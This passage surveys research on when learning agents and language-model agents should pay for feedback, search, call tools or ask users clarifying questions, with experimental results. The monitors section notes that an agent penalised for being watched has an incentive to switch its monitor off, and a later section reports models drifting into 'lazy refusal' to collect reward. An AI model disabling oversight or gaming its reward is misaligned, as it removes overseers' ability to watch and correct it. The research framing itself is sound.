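The designer sets α, and a higher value makes the agent query for longer.

For example, suppose the agent has tried the second-best arm 9 times and it seems 0.2 worse than the best. Then m̂ = 2 × (10 × 0.2)² = 8, so at a fee of 2, changing the agent's mind would cost about 16. Suppose α is 1 and the agent expects to lose an average of 0.01 per round by committing now. With 2,000 rounds left, its expected regret is 20, which is more than 16, so it queries; with 1,000 rounds left, the regret is only 10, so it commits.

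Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds, with query fees of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best of the other methods, but it was more reliable across the two fees. Some of the other methods didn't account for the fee and sometimes did badly as a result. In a test with six arms and a fee of 2, the heuristic did slightly better than stopping at a time fixed in advance. It was also much less sensitive to its setting α than the fixed rule was to the stopping time.

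Tucker and colleagues propose a different test, based on an upper bound on the agent's loss per round. The agent multiplies the amount one more result would lower this bound by the number of rounds left, and queries if the product is at least the fee. Suppose the bound is 1/√k after k queries, and there are 16,000 rounds. The agent should then make about 400 queries if each costs 1, and about 100 if each costs 8. This rule avoids the myopic trap because a result can tighten the bound without changing the agent's choice.

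In tests on two-armed bandits with a fee of 1 and between 1,000 and 100,000 rounds, the mind-changing heuristic committed to an arm earlier than the rule of Tucker and colleagues, but it was much more likely to choose the wrong one. These mistakes did little harm when the arms were similar or the run was short. With larger gaps between the arms or longer runs, Tucker and colleagues' rule did better.

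### Rewards that are not worth knowing

When actions also change the state, some rewards can't affect the agent's plan. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position. The agent gets the same reward for being there under every policy, so it should never pay to learn that reward.

Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two simple worlds. In Late Fork, the agent walks down a corridor and has a choice only at the end, so it should query only there. In Early Fork, it chooses between two corridors at the start. The rewards along both corridors affect that choice, so it should query everywhere.

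The agent sees the state for free, so it can learn how its actions change the world without paying to see any rewards. Krueger and colleagues point out that it should sometimes do this first, so that it can then direct its queries to the states that matter.

They turn this into a quota of queries for each action in each state:

quota = k × (episodes left) × (value of knowing the reward) ÷ c

The designer chooses k. This quota depends on the fee and on what is at stake, unlike the fixed quota in Dyna-ATMQ. Krueger and colleagues tested it over 4,096 episodes with fees of 1 and 10. In a world with a long unavoidable corridor, it did better than methods that gave every state the same quota. In a simple chain of ten states, it queried too much and did worse. With the high fee, an agent that never queried did remarkably well on the chain, probably because the task was hard to learn and the agent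 started with optimistic beliefs. Krueger and colleagues caution that these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

### Planning queries with tree search

Schulze and Evans treat the agent's beliefs about rewards and transitions as part of the state. A query changes the state by changing those beliefs, so a planner can compare it with any other action and doesn't need a separate rule for queries.

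The first planner tested was BAMCP, an existing method that simulates many possible futures. It rarely queried, because its simulations were largely random beyond the part of the future it had already explored. A query is worth its cost only if the agent uses the answer many times afterwards. An agent acting randomly doesn't do this, so queries appeared to have a cost and no benefit. BAMCP also relied on a learner trained on real rewards, which had no data unless the agent queried.

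Their improved version, BAMCP++, has a learner inside each simulation that uses the simulated answers. It also averages several simulations before it judges an option. They tested both planners on two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, with a query cost of 0.5. In runs of more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ earned about as much as an agent that always played the better arm and paid for three queries. BAMCP did little better than choosing at random.

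The next table shows average total rewards after fees. First-N queries the reward the first N times the agent takes each action in each state. Each episode in the forks has five steps and a maximum reward of 1.

| Problem | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random worlds | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
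| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ chose its queries better than First-N in the random worlds, but First-N did better on the longer tasks. There, BAMCP++ had to cover many more possible futures with the same 200,000 simulations per decision, while First-N had more time to benefit from its early queries. First-N also had an advantage because all the rewards were about equally noisy. If some had been much noisier than others, no single N would have suited them all.

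### When contexts and prices differ

In many applications, the agent sees some details of each case before it acts. A content moderation system, for example, sees the message it has to judge. Even after it stops querying about familiar messages, it may still benefit from a human judgment on an unusual one, so it shouldn't stop querying permanently. Tucker and colleagues adapted their rule to such problems and tested it on records of which news articles Yahoo! users clicked. The rule performed as well as a model that had trained on all the data without paying any fees.

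The price of feedback can also vary. Schur and colleagues give the example of evaluating generative AI, where a short factual answer is cheap to check but a long mathematical derivation may need an expert. If similar actions have similar rewards, the agent can learn about an expensive action by querying cheaper ones like it. In a simulation designed to allow this, the regret of their algorithm stayed almost constant as the highest fee rose, while the regret of two algorithms from Tucker and colleagues increased. The comparison favours the newer algorithm because the older ones were built for a single fee and had to treat every query as if it cost the maximum.

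### Monitors

Whether an agent sees its reward can depend on its circumstances as well as on whether it pays for feedback. A household robot may get feedback only when its owner is home or a working sensor is nearby. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) model this with a monitor, a process that determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor has its own state, such as whether the owner is home, and the agent can influence the monitor through actions such as asking for feedback or switching on a camera. These actions can have their own positive or negative reward.

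At each step, the agent receives either a reward signal or ⊥, which means it saw no reward. Its goal is to maximise the discounted sum of all its rewards, including those it doesn't see. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent always sees the reward if it asks.

The agent must not treat ⊥ as a reward of 0. Otherwise, a robot whose owner scolds it for spilling water would learn that spilling water is harmless when the owner is out. Parisi and colleagues instead have the agent build a model of the reward from the feedback it gets, and use this model when the monitor shows nothing.

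*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a corridor with a button that switches monitoring on. Each step with monitoring on reduces the agent's total reward, but without monitoring the agent can't learn that the goal is at the far end. The agent has to press the button to learn the best policy, which is to walk to the goal with monitoring off.

An agent that loses reward for being monitored has a reason to switch the monitor off once it knows its rewards. This could be a problem if people want to keep watching the agent after it has learned. Parisi and colleagues note that the monitor's own reward doesn't have to be negative, so a designer can avoid penalizing the agent for being watched.

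### Rewards the agent may never see

If the monitor never reveals some of the rewards, the agent may be unable to find out which policy is best, however long it learns. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the agent can still guarantee finding the best policy under the assumption that every reward it can never see has the lowest possible value.

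In the paper's example, one path leads to gold and another to a snake. A third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees the outcome. The agent assumes the worst about rewards it can't see, so it takes the gold. Its policy therefore earns at least as much as it expects, but it may pass up the treasure forever.

An agent that is pessimistic from the start would never find out which rewards it can see. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes to search for rewards the agent hasn't seen yet, during which the agent favors actions whose rewards might still appear. After 100 failed attempts, for instance, the agent can be 95% confident that the chance of seeing the reward is below about 3% per attempt. In practice, the number of search episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so the agent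 follows the pessimistic plan most of the time.

The agent may still do noticeably worse than this guarantee at some steps, and the bound on the number of such steps grows with 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If the monitor works only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as high as if it always works. Kazemipour and colleagues tested such a monitor in a grid with several squares whose large penalties the agent could never see. Their algorithm learned to avoid these squares, while an earlier algorithm kept visiting them. When the researchers told the agent in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps to learn. In 48 other tests, the new algorithm did better than the earlier one in 43 and about equally well in the rest.

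That algorithm counts visits to each state, so it works only for problems with a manageable number of states. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses neural networks to predict unseen rewards from similar ones the agent has seen. A simulated plant-watering robot, for example, could apply what it learned from monitored plants to unmonitored ones. Agents using this method behaved nearly optimally in some worlds where an agent that treats every state separately can't identify the best policy.

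The network can also generalise too far. A robot that has learned that dry plants need water might water a cactus. To reduce this risk, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several reward models and choose a policy that does well on average under the worst few. Where the models' predictions differ, the robot acts cautiously. But if the models are all wrong in the same way, the robot has no sign that it should be cautious, so this method doesn't offer the worst-case guarantee of Kazemipour and colleagues.

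### Training with scarce human feedback

Much of this work starts from the fact that people can often judge an agent's behavior but can't write down a reward function in advance. Krueger and colleagues give the examples of driving in a busy city and holding a conversation. Tucker and colleagues connect their results to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems when human judgment is scarce.

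If what people want stays the same, the results suggest that the agent should ask for most of its feedback early, when it can use each answer for longest. They also suggest asking about actions where an answer could change the policy, and asking more when the agent will face the same choices many times. Rating a random sample of the agent's actions would waste part of the budget on steps it has to take anyway.

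The models leave out some of the costs of human feedback. Krueger and colleagues point out that keeping someone ready to answer immediately is itself expensive, and that people can't respond instantly to an agent that acts much faster than they do. They suggest letting the query cost vary with the situation.

Kazemipour and colleagues also assume that the monitor either shows the true reward or shows nothing, but human judges make mistakes. Random errors average out over many queries, but if a judge consistently approves of something harmful, more queries to the same judge will only make the agent more confident that it is good. An agent that has stopped querying also won't find out if the judge later notices the mistake, so a designer who expects corrections has a reason to have the agent keep requesting some feedback even after it calculates that it should stop.

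## Do language-model agents check facts when checking pays?

A language model is a program trained on a very large number of examples to predict text. It becomes an agent when it can also search the web, read files and run code. The agent faces the bookkeeper's problem many times in a single task. It may recall a date from memory, assume that a file's columns are separated by commas, or write a function that looks correct. Each time, it can go ahead or check first.

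The hidden state is whether the remembered fact, the file format or the code is right. Searches, file reads and test runs are measurements. They take time, cost money and use tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. Most of these decisions are more like the invoice example than the machine example, because the facts don't change in the meantime.

The difficult part for a language-model agent is estimating how likely its belief is to be true. The planners in earlier sections started with a probability or estimated one by counting. A language model can state its confidence, but that number may have little to do with how often it is right.

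### The retrieval rule

Suppose an agent can answer a factual question from memory or search first. Let p be the probability that its answer from memory is right, and q the probability that its answer after a search is right. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and searching multiplies the reward by γ. Answering from memory is then worth p, and searching is worth γq, so the agent should search if:

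γq ≥ p

This is the same as q − p ≥ (1 − γ)q. The left side is the value of information, and the right side is the expected loss from the discount. The loss is proportional to q because the discount only reduces the reward for a correct answer. If searching carried a fixed penalty c instead, the agent should search when q − p ≥ c.

For example, suppose the agent is right 58% of the time after a search. If γ is 0.5, it should search only when its chance of being right from memory is 29% or less. An agent that is 35% sure should answer without searching, though it will probably be wrong. If γ is 0.9, it should search whenever that chance is 52% or less.

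Under the rule, a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, which is reasonable for a quiz. For a question about a drug dose, the agent has to include the loss from a mistake, as in the invoice example, and should search even when it is much more confident. Ding and colleagues, who use the rule as their standard for good decisions, also estimate a single q for all questions. Facts that a model doesn't remember are probably also harder to find, so a single q may overstate the value of searching on the most obscure questions.

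### Supplying the probabilities

*Calibrate-Then-Act* separates the agent's belief from its decision. Ding and colleagues estimate the relevant probabilities, put them in the prompt, and leave the model to work out what to do. They tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters and a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it acts.

Their first test was the puzzle with one prize and a discount, solved in an earlier section. The model played 100 games with three boxes. They always gave it the discount factor, but gave it the probabilities in only some conditions.

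| Condition | Games that followed the optimal policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no thinking | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, thinking | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no thinking | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities, thinking | 94% | 0.625 |
| Optimal policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The rise from 23% to 94% partly reflects access to the probabilities. Without them, even a perfect reasoner would often miss the optimal policy, because it would have to treat the boxes as equally likely. The rise from 20% to 94% is better evidence of the effect of reasoning, because the model saw the probabilities in both conditions but reasoned about them in only one. In one game, the probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. Without thinking, the model began by checking the least likely box. With thinking, it committed to the most likely box after calculating that committing was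 worth 0.68 and checking that box first was worth 0.192.

The second test used 1,000 questions from PopQA, a collection of questions about little-known facts. The model could search once before answering, with a discount factor that varied by question from 0.1 to 0.65. The researchers didn't know the probability that the model would be right, so they prompted the model for a confidence estimate.

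The model's stated confidence was badly calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the usual measure, was 0.618. This measure groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The model answered only 23% of the questions correctly from memory, so it must have been extremely overconfident. The researchers reduced the error to 0.029 with isotonic regression, which uses a separate set of questions to learn how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence.

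| Strategy | Questions searched | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| Model without thinking | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Model with thinking | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Model with thinking and corrected confidence | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

With the corrected confidence, the model searched more when the penalty for searching was low and less when it was high. But its reward rose by only 0.010, and the paper reports no significance test for that difference.

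One likely reason is that a well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. An agent that put its chance of being right at 23% for every PopQA question would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't tell which questions to search. Isotonic regression can't fix this because it adjusts the model's confidence scores without ever reversing their order.

The averages in the table give a rough estimate of the value of better self-knowledge. An agent that searched whenever γ was above 0.39 (0.226/0.578), regardless of the question, would earn about 0.26. An agent that knew which of its answers were right would earn about 0.36, assuming that a search never spoils a right answer. The model achieved about a quarter of that improvement with its own judgment and about a third with the corrected confidence.

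### Testing a file before reading it

In the third test, the agent had to answer a question about a data file without knowing its format. The columns could be separated by commas, semicolons or tabs, there were two possible quotation marks, and the first line might need skipping. The agent could test any of these properties, or run code based on its best guess and see whether it worked. Each action multiplied the reward by a discount factor. The researchers varied the penalty for running code from half to four times the penalty for a test.

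File names hinted at the format. For example, "tsv" in the name made tabs more likely. A tiny separate network learned to predict the format from the name and got each property right 67% of the time on average. That was about as good as possible, because the researchers had drawn the formats at random.

The agent should change its strategy depending on how much a test reduces the reward. For example, suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8 and the agent's best guess about each of three properties is right 67% of the time, so all three guesses are right 30% of the time. Assume that a failed run doesn't reveal which guess was wrong, so the agent then has to test all three properties.

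| Price of running code | Run code first, test only if it fails | Test everything first |
|---|---|---|
| Half a test | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Four tests | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Ding and colleagues also trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the discounted reward. The training set had 1,400 tasks, each repeated at four prices. On 300 new tasks, the results were:

| Method | Tests | Code runs | Accuracy | Reward |
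|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Untrained model with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model always ran at least one test before its first piece of code, whatever the prices, even though the prompt stated them and the training tasks included all the file-name hints. When its prompt included the probabilities, the model often ran code first if the price of running it was low.

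The whole gain came from those cases. Supplying the probabilities raised the reward by 0.022 when running code cost half as much as a test and by 0.012 when the two cost the same. It made no significant difference at the two higher costs of running code, because the habit of testing first already worked well there. A fixed strategy of running code first, using the same probabilities, did about as well as the trained model at every cost except the highest, so the trained model's main advantage was that nobody had to choose a strategy for it.

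The method also depends on good probabilities. When the researchers scrambled some of the predictions so that only 52% were right, the reward fell to 0.251, the same as when every format was equally likely. When the predictions were confident and wrong, it fell to 0.203. The decline is smooth, as Ding and colleagues say, but 0.251 is already less than the 0.259 the model earned after ordinary reinforcement learning, so mediocre probabilities may be worse than none.

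These experiments show that a small model can weigh costs correctly once it has the numbers, but they can't show whether larger models need the same help. The tasks were also unusually well specified, since the prompt stated the exact cost of every check and, for PopQA, how accurate the model would be after a search. A coding agent in a real project has hundreds of possible checks and usually isn't told the cost of any of them.

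### Too many checks, and sometimes too few

Tests of other models mostly find that they check too much. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 kinds of task in easy, medium and hard versions and tested six open models with up to 70 billion parameters. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, and a hard one for the product of two numbers in the trillions. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, used tools 1,482 times on 750 easy tasks.

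Telling a model that tools are expensive and should be used sparingly also removed necessary calls. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, reducing calls by an average of one per task lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B made about 0.5 fewer calls per easy task, and its accuracy rose slightly on those tasks and barely fell on hard ones.

Stronger models also overuse tools, though less. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average of 0.93 tool calls on simple questions that the models could answer without help. The leading commercial models made the fewest calls, but access to tools still lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 on these questions by 11.5%. The paper attributes this drop to irrelevant text from the tools interfering with the model's reasoning.

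By Good's theorem, a free observation can't make an agent worse off on average if the agent responds to it properly. Language-model agents don't always respond properly, and search results can mislead them. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Across nine models, searching raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but on the unanswerable ones it reduced how often the models correctly declined to answer, from 54.7% to 47.7%.

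Xie and colleagues found that longer reasoning used more tokens without improving overall accuracy. They divided the total tokens used across all responses by the number of correct ones, counting each search as 500 tokens. When OpenAI's o4-mini moved from low to high reasoning effort, this figure rose from 517 to 1,492 tokens per correct response, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. In a separate test, the same model's accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches.

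Training may be part of the cause. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that, in its tests, models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers used tools 65% more than other open models. If training rewards right answers and doesn't penalize searching, it gives the model no incentive to learn when a search is unnecessary.

### Knowing that a search is useless and searching anyway

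An agent might check too much because it misjudges its evidence, or because it judges the evidence correctly but doesn't act on that judgment. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two causes. The researchers gave agents a search tool, a limit of eight actions, and questions that required combining two facts. In some runs, the tool returned unrelated paragraphs without indicating an error. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the question didn't affect the agent itself.

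The agents recognised the useless results 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

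Zhang and colleagues also asked the agents how likely they were to succeed if they answered immediately and if they continued searching. Llama-3.1-8B usually kept searching even when its own estimates favoured answering. It answered at only 32 of 595 such points.

The original instructions mentioned no limit on searches and no charge for them, which could also excuse the behavior. The researchers therefore tried several additions to the prompt:

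- When they stated the limit, the smaller models mostly answered with their last permitted action. When they doubled the limit, the models roughly doubled their searches of the failing source without getting more answers right.
- When they charged 0.05 per search, against 1 for a correct answer, the smaller models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, and did well overall, but when it stopped had little to do with what it had found.
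- When they told the agents to answer after five useless results in a row, only two of the four open models followed the rule even partly.

Without prompting, Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model in the study, was the only one whose decision to stop depended partly on the evidence. It still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where it should have stopped under the five-result rule.

Thinking mode made Qwen3-32B give up on the tool too early in some cases. With thinking on, the model answered from memory on 97% of the questions where the tool had failed for good, compared with 11% with thinking off. But it also gave up before seeing any real result on 47% of the questions where the tool recovered after two failures.

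These results seem to conflict with the box puzzle, where Qwen3-8B acted on the puzzle's probabilities almost perfectly. But Qwen3-8B also ignored those probabilities when it didn't think first, and the agents in most of the search experiments had thinking turned off. When Zhang and colleagues turned thinking on, they gave the agents no probabilities. Agents may need both explicit reasoning and good probabilities to decide well when to check.

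Models may already encode how likely they are to fail without a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict this failure from models' internal activity just before they responded. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time. It was still right at least 83% of the time when both tasks came from the same difficulty level, so it wasn't only detecting whether a task came from the easy or the hard set.

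### Putting a price on each search during training

If a model overuses tools because training doesn't penalize their use, an obvious remedy is to add a penalty. In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by a penalty that depends on the number of searches. They prove that the best policy then follows the same threshold as the retrieval rule. The model answers from memory if and only if its expected accuracy is higher than the highest reward it could get by seeking help. The model can learn what it knows from its rewards, so nobody has to estimate this.

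The penalty depends on how an attempt compares with other attempts at the same question. If the correct attempt with the fewest searches used n, an attempt with m searches has its reward multiplied by, for instance, 0.8^(m − n). So if a question needs two searches, the first two aren't penalized. In the strictest version, an attempt that searches gets no reward if another attempt answered correctly without searching.

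The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of three question sets. The table covers two of them: Natural Questions, where answering usually takes one fact, and HotpotQA, where it takes two.

| Training | Natural Questions: accuracy | Searches | HotpotQA: accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 57.3% | 1.00 | 56.3% | 3.00 |
| Mild price | 58.9% | 1.00 | 44.8% | 0.81 |
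| Strict price | 52.4% | 0.49 | 27.0% | 0 |
| Strict price after a warm start | 56.4% | 0.64 | 53.3% | 1.10 |

With a mild penalty for searching, the model searched exactly once for every question in Natural Questions, including those it could answer alone. With a strict penalty, it answered about half of them from memory, but on HotpotQA it stopped searching altogether and its accuracy halved. The warm start prevented this collapse. Before the main training, the researchers showed the model 1,000 examples in which a program had picked the number of searches at random. About a third of these examples ended in wrong answers, so they taught the model little about when to search. They only ensured that it would try answering with no search, one search and several searches during training, and so could find out how worthwhile each was. Under the mild penalty, the model still searched once for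 almost every question in Natural Questions, even after the warm start.

After the warm start and training with the strict penalty on searching, the model answered 36% of the Natural Questions from memory and got 57.4% of those right. It searched for nearly all the rest and got 55.8% of those right, which suggests that it mostly chose the right questions to answer from memory. Gul and colleagues also removed the search tool and counted every attempted search as "I don't know". The model then declined 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and 19% of those the original model always got right.

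Training with a penalty for asking for help failed when the helper was perfect. The researchers replaced the search engine with one that always returned the correct answer, and within 50 training steps every version of the model was asking for help on every question. The model would still have done best by answering familiar questions without help. But asking always earned some reward, while answering from memory rarely did early in training, so the model stopped trying to answer from memory. The agent that never inspects its machine makes the opposite mistake for the same reason.

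The strict penalty also has a weakness, because a single lucky guess makes every search for that question look unnecessary. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing right and makes five attempts without searching, at least one will be right 67% of the time. The attempts that used search then receive no reward, although the model would usually have been wrong without searching.

*AdaSearch* (2025) warns that designers have to tune such penalties by trial and error, and that agents may avoid necessary searches to collect the reward. It instead trains a model separately to answer from memory, to answer with search, and to decide explicitly which a question needs, and it rewards only the outcomes. Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance also encourages it to skip searches, because refusing takes one step and searching takes several. Models then drift into what *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026)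 calls "lazy refusal", which the paper counters by adjusting the reward for refusing as training goes on.

A model trained at one search price also learns to search at a fixed rate. If searches later become ten times cheaper, it will keep searching as rarely as before unless it has learned to respond to a stated price. The file-reading test shows that this is hard to teach, since the model trained at four prices but learned one routine for all of them.

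### Leaving the decision to a separate program

Giving a language model probabilities or training it with penalties for checking still leaves the final choice to the model. A designer can instead have a program calculate when to check. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) tried this with a version of the game Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* One player has up to 40 shots to sink hidden ships on an 8 × 8 grid and may ask a partner, who sees the whole board, up to 15 yes-or-no questions.

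On their own, the weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, asked nearly all of their 15 questions. Llama-4-Scout typically used them up at the start of the game, and 18.5% of its questions could not have given it any new information. People and GPT-5 asked about eight and saved some for later in the game. There was no penalty for using all 15 questions, but a player who waits until after a few shots can use the results to choose what to ask.

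The researchers' program keeps a large sample of boards that fit everything the player has seen. It takes possible questions from the language model and picks the one expected to remove the most uncertainty. It then compares the best available shot now with the best shot after hearing the answer, and asks if:

0.95 × (expected chance of a hit after the answer) > (chance of a hit now)

For example, if the best shot now has a 40% chance of hitting, a question that would raise this to 45% is worth asking, since 0.95 × 0.45 is about 0.43, which is more than 0.40. A question that would raise it only to 42% isn't worth asking, since 0.95 × 0.42 is just under 0.40. The rule is myopic because it counts only the next shot.

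Grand and colleagues scored each game from 0 to 1, combining the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. The full program raised Llama-4-Scout's score from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78, while GPT-5 scored 0.72 without it. Llama-4-Scout with the program beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons, at about 1% of the cost. GPT-5's score didn't improve significantly when the program chose its questions or its shots. The researchers didn't test GPT-5 with the rule for when to ask, because doing so was too expensive.

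Better questions removed much more uncertainty but, on their own, raised the two weaker models' scores by less than 0.03. The models couldn't use the answers to choose good shots, and the shots improved only when the program chose them too. Howard's objection to measuring information in bits applies here, but the answers helped little because the models used them poorly, not because the decision didn't depend on them.

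The program works because the rules of Battleship are easy to write down and can be used to generate possible boards. No one can write rules that generate all the ways a large piece of software might be broken, or everything that might be true of an obscure historical figure. Grand and colleagues suggest learning a model of the world instead, but an error in that model would affect every decision the program makes.

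Simpler programs avoid this problem by making fewer decisions. Zhang and colleagues let the agent judge each search result, but after five useless results in a row the surrounding software removed every option except answering. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate from 50% to 60% across tools that worked, failed or recovered. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 40% to 51% when the tool had failed permanently, but its average gain across all conditions wasn't significant. When the researchers doubled the limit on actions, the agents still stopped at the same point. A cutoff of five suited tools that recovered within three failures, but an agent under this rule can give up just before a slower tool starts working again.

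Sun and colleagues used their classifier in a similar way. When it predicts that the model can manage without a tool, their software begins the model's reply with a sentence saying so, and the model continues from there. This removed 38% of tool calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. The designer can adjust the classifier's threshold as prices change, without retraining the model. But the method requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent out their models usually don't provide.

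Deciding whether to run a single optional search may not require a language model. Once someone has estimated p and q, a one-line program can apply the rule γq ≥ p. The PopQA comparison doesn't include such a program, so it is unclear whether the model's reasoning worked better than applying the rule to the same corrected confidence. The model's judgment matters more in a long coding task, where the agent has to think of what might be wrong before anyone can estimate how likely it is or how much effort a check would take.

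## When should an agent ask the user what is wanted?

A coding agent can't look up what its user has in mind the way it can open a file to check its format. If someone writes "book me the flight to London next Friday" on a Wednesday, they may mean the Friday in two days or the one in nine. The hidden state is now the user's intention, and the agent measures it by asking the user a clarifying question.

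Asking interrupts the user, who has to read the question and reply, and the task may have to wait until they do. But the user also loses if the agent guesses wrong. As with any other observation, the agent should ask if it expects the answer to improve its next action by enough to outweigh the interruption and delay. This is difficult to judge because the agent has to come up with the user's possible intentions and their probabilities.

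### Working out what a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get most of these numbers from the language model itself. Their method starts from a list of possible intentions and repeats six steps:

1. The model gives each intention a probability, based on the conversation so far.
2. The program averages the utility of each available action over these intentions. The highest average is the value of acting now.
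3. The model proposes a few questions that have a small set of possible answers, such as yes and no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each intention would reply. Together with the probabilities from step 1, this gives the chance of each reply.
5. The program adds each imagined reply to the conversation, gets new probabilities from the model and finds the best action. Averaging over the replies gives the value of acting after the question.
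6. The program subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of a question, c. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it acts.

In the flight example, suppose the agent is 80% sure that the user means the later Friday. Booking the right flight is worth 1, booking the wrong one is worth −2, and asking a question is worth −0.1. Booking the later flight without asking is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. If the agent asks which date, it books the right flight and gets 1. Asking therefore adds 0.6, or 0.5 after subtracting the 0.1 for the question.

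The agent could also ask whether the user wants an aisle seat. If it is 90% sure that they do, and the wrong seat loses only 0.1, the answer is worth 0.01. The agent should ask about the date and choose the seat itself.

The date question would also lose most of its value if mistakes were easy to fix. If having to exchange a wrong ticket reduced the value of the booking by only 0.1, including the user's trouble, booking immediately would be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Asking would add 0.02, so the agent should book first.

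### Results in four domains

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains:

- **Animals:** The agent identifies one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. A correct guess earns 1.
- **Diagnosis:** The agent picks one of 15 medical conditions, using records of real conversations between doctors and patients. A correct diagnosis earns 10.
- **Flights:** The agent sees five earlier choices by a user and predicts which of three new flights the user would prefer.
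- **Shopping:** The agent buys a product online after the researchers have removed details such as size and colour from the request. Another model scores the purchase from 0 to 1.

They compared it with four simpler strategies. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 with a penalty of 0.05 per question. The first column combines ten animal games and one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20. The results for the fixed number and the confidence threshold use whichever setting worked best in that domain, which a designer wouldn't know in advance.

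| Strategy | Animals and diagnosis | Flights | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Ask when the model feels unsure | 2.89 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Ask a fixed number of questions | 8.30 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Ask until confidence reaches a threshold | 7.84 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Value of information | 9.07 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The method did best in the guessing games and on flights, but in the shopping task it was slightly better never to ask.

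Two games show why a confidence threshold does badly when the stakes differ. With a threshold of 90%, the agent asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca, although it had the right animal by the eighth. In the diagnosis game, it reached 90% after nine questions and stopped with the wrong answer. The value-of-information method asked fewer questions about the animal and more about the diagnosis, and got both right.

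Dong and colleagues also varied the cost of a question in the guessing games, this time with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Cost per question | Best simpler strategy | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 1.36 points in high-cost settings, but the method lost to a simpler strategy at the two highest costs. Its advantage at a cost of 0.05 may also be smaller than it looks, because the appendix has lower figures for the same model and cost, with 4.05 for the method and 3.79 for a model that asked when it was unsure.

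When asking had a cost of 0.20, the best strategy was never to ask. An agent with accurate probabilities would do at least as well as that on average, because it would ask only when it expected to gain. The model must therefore have overestimated the value of its questions.

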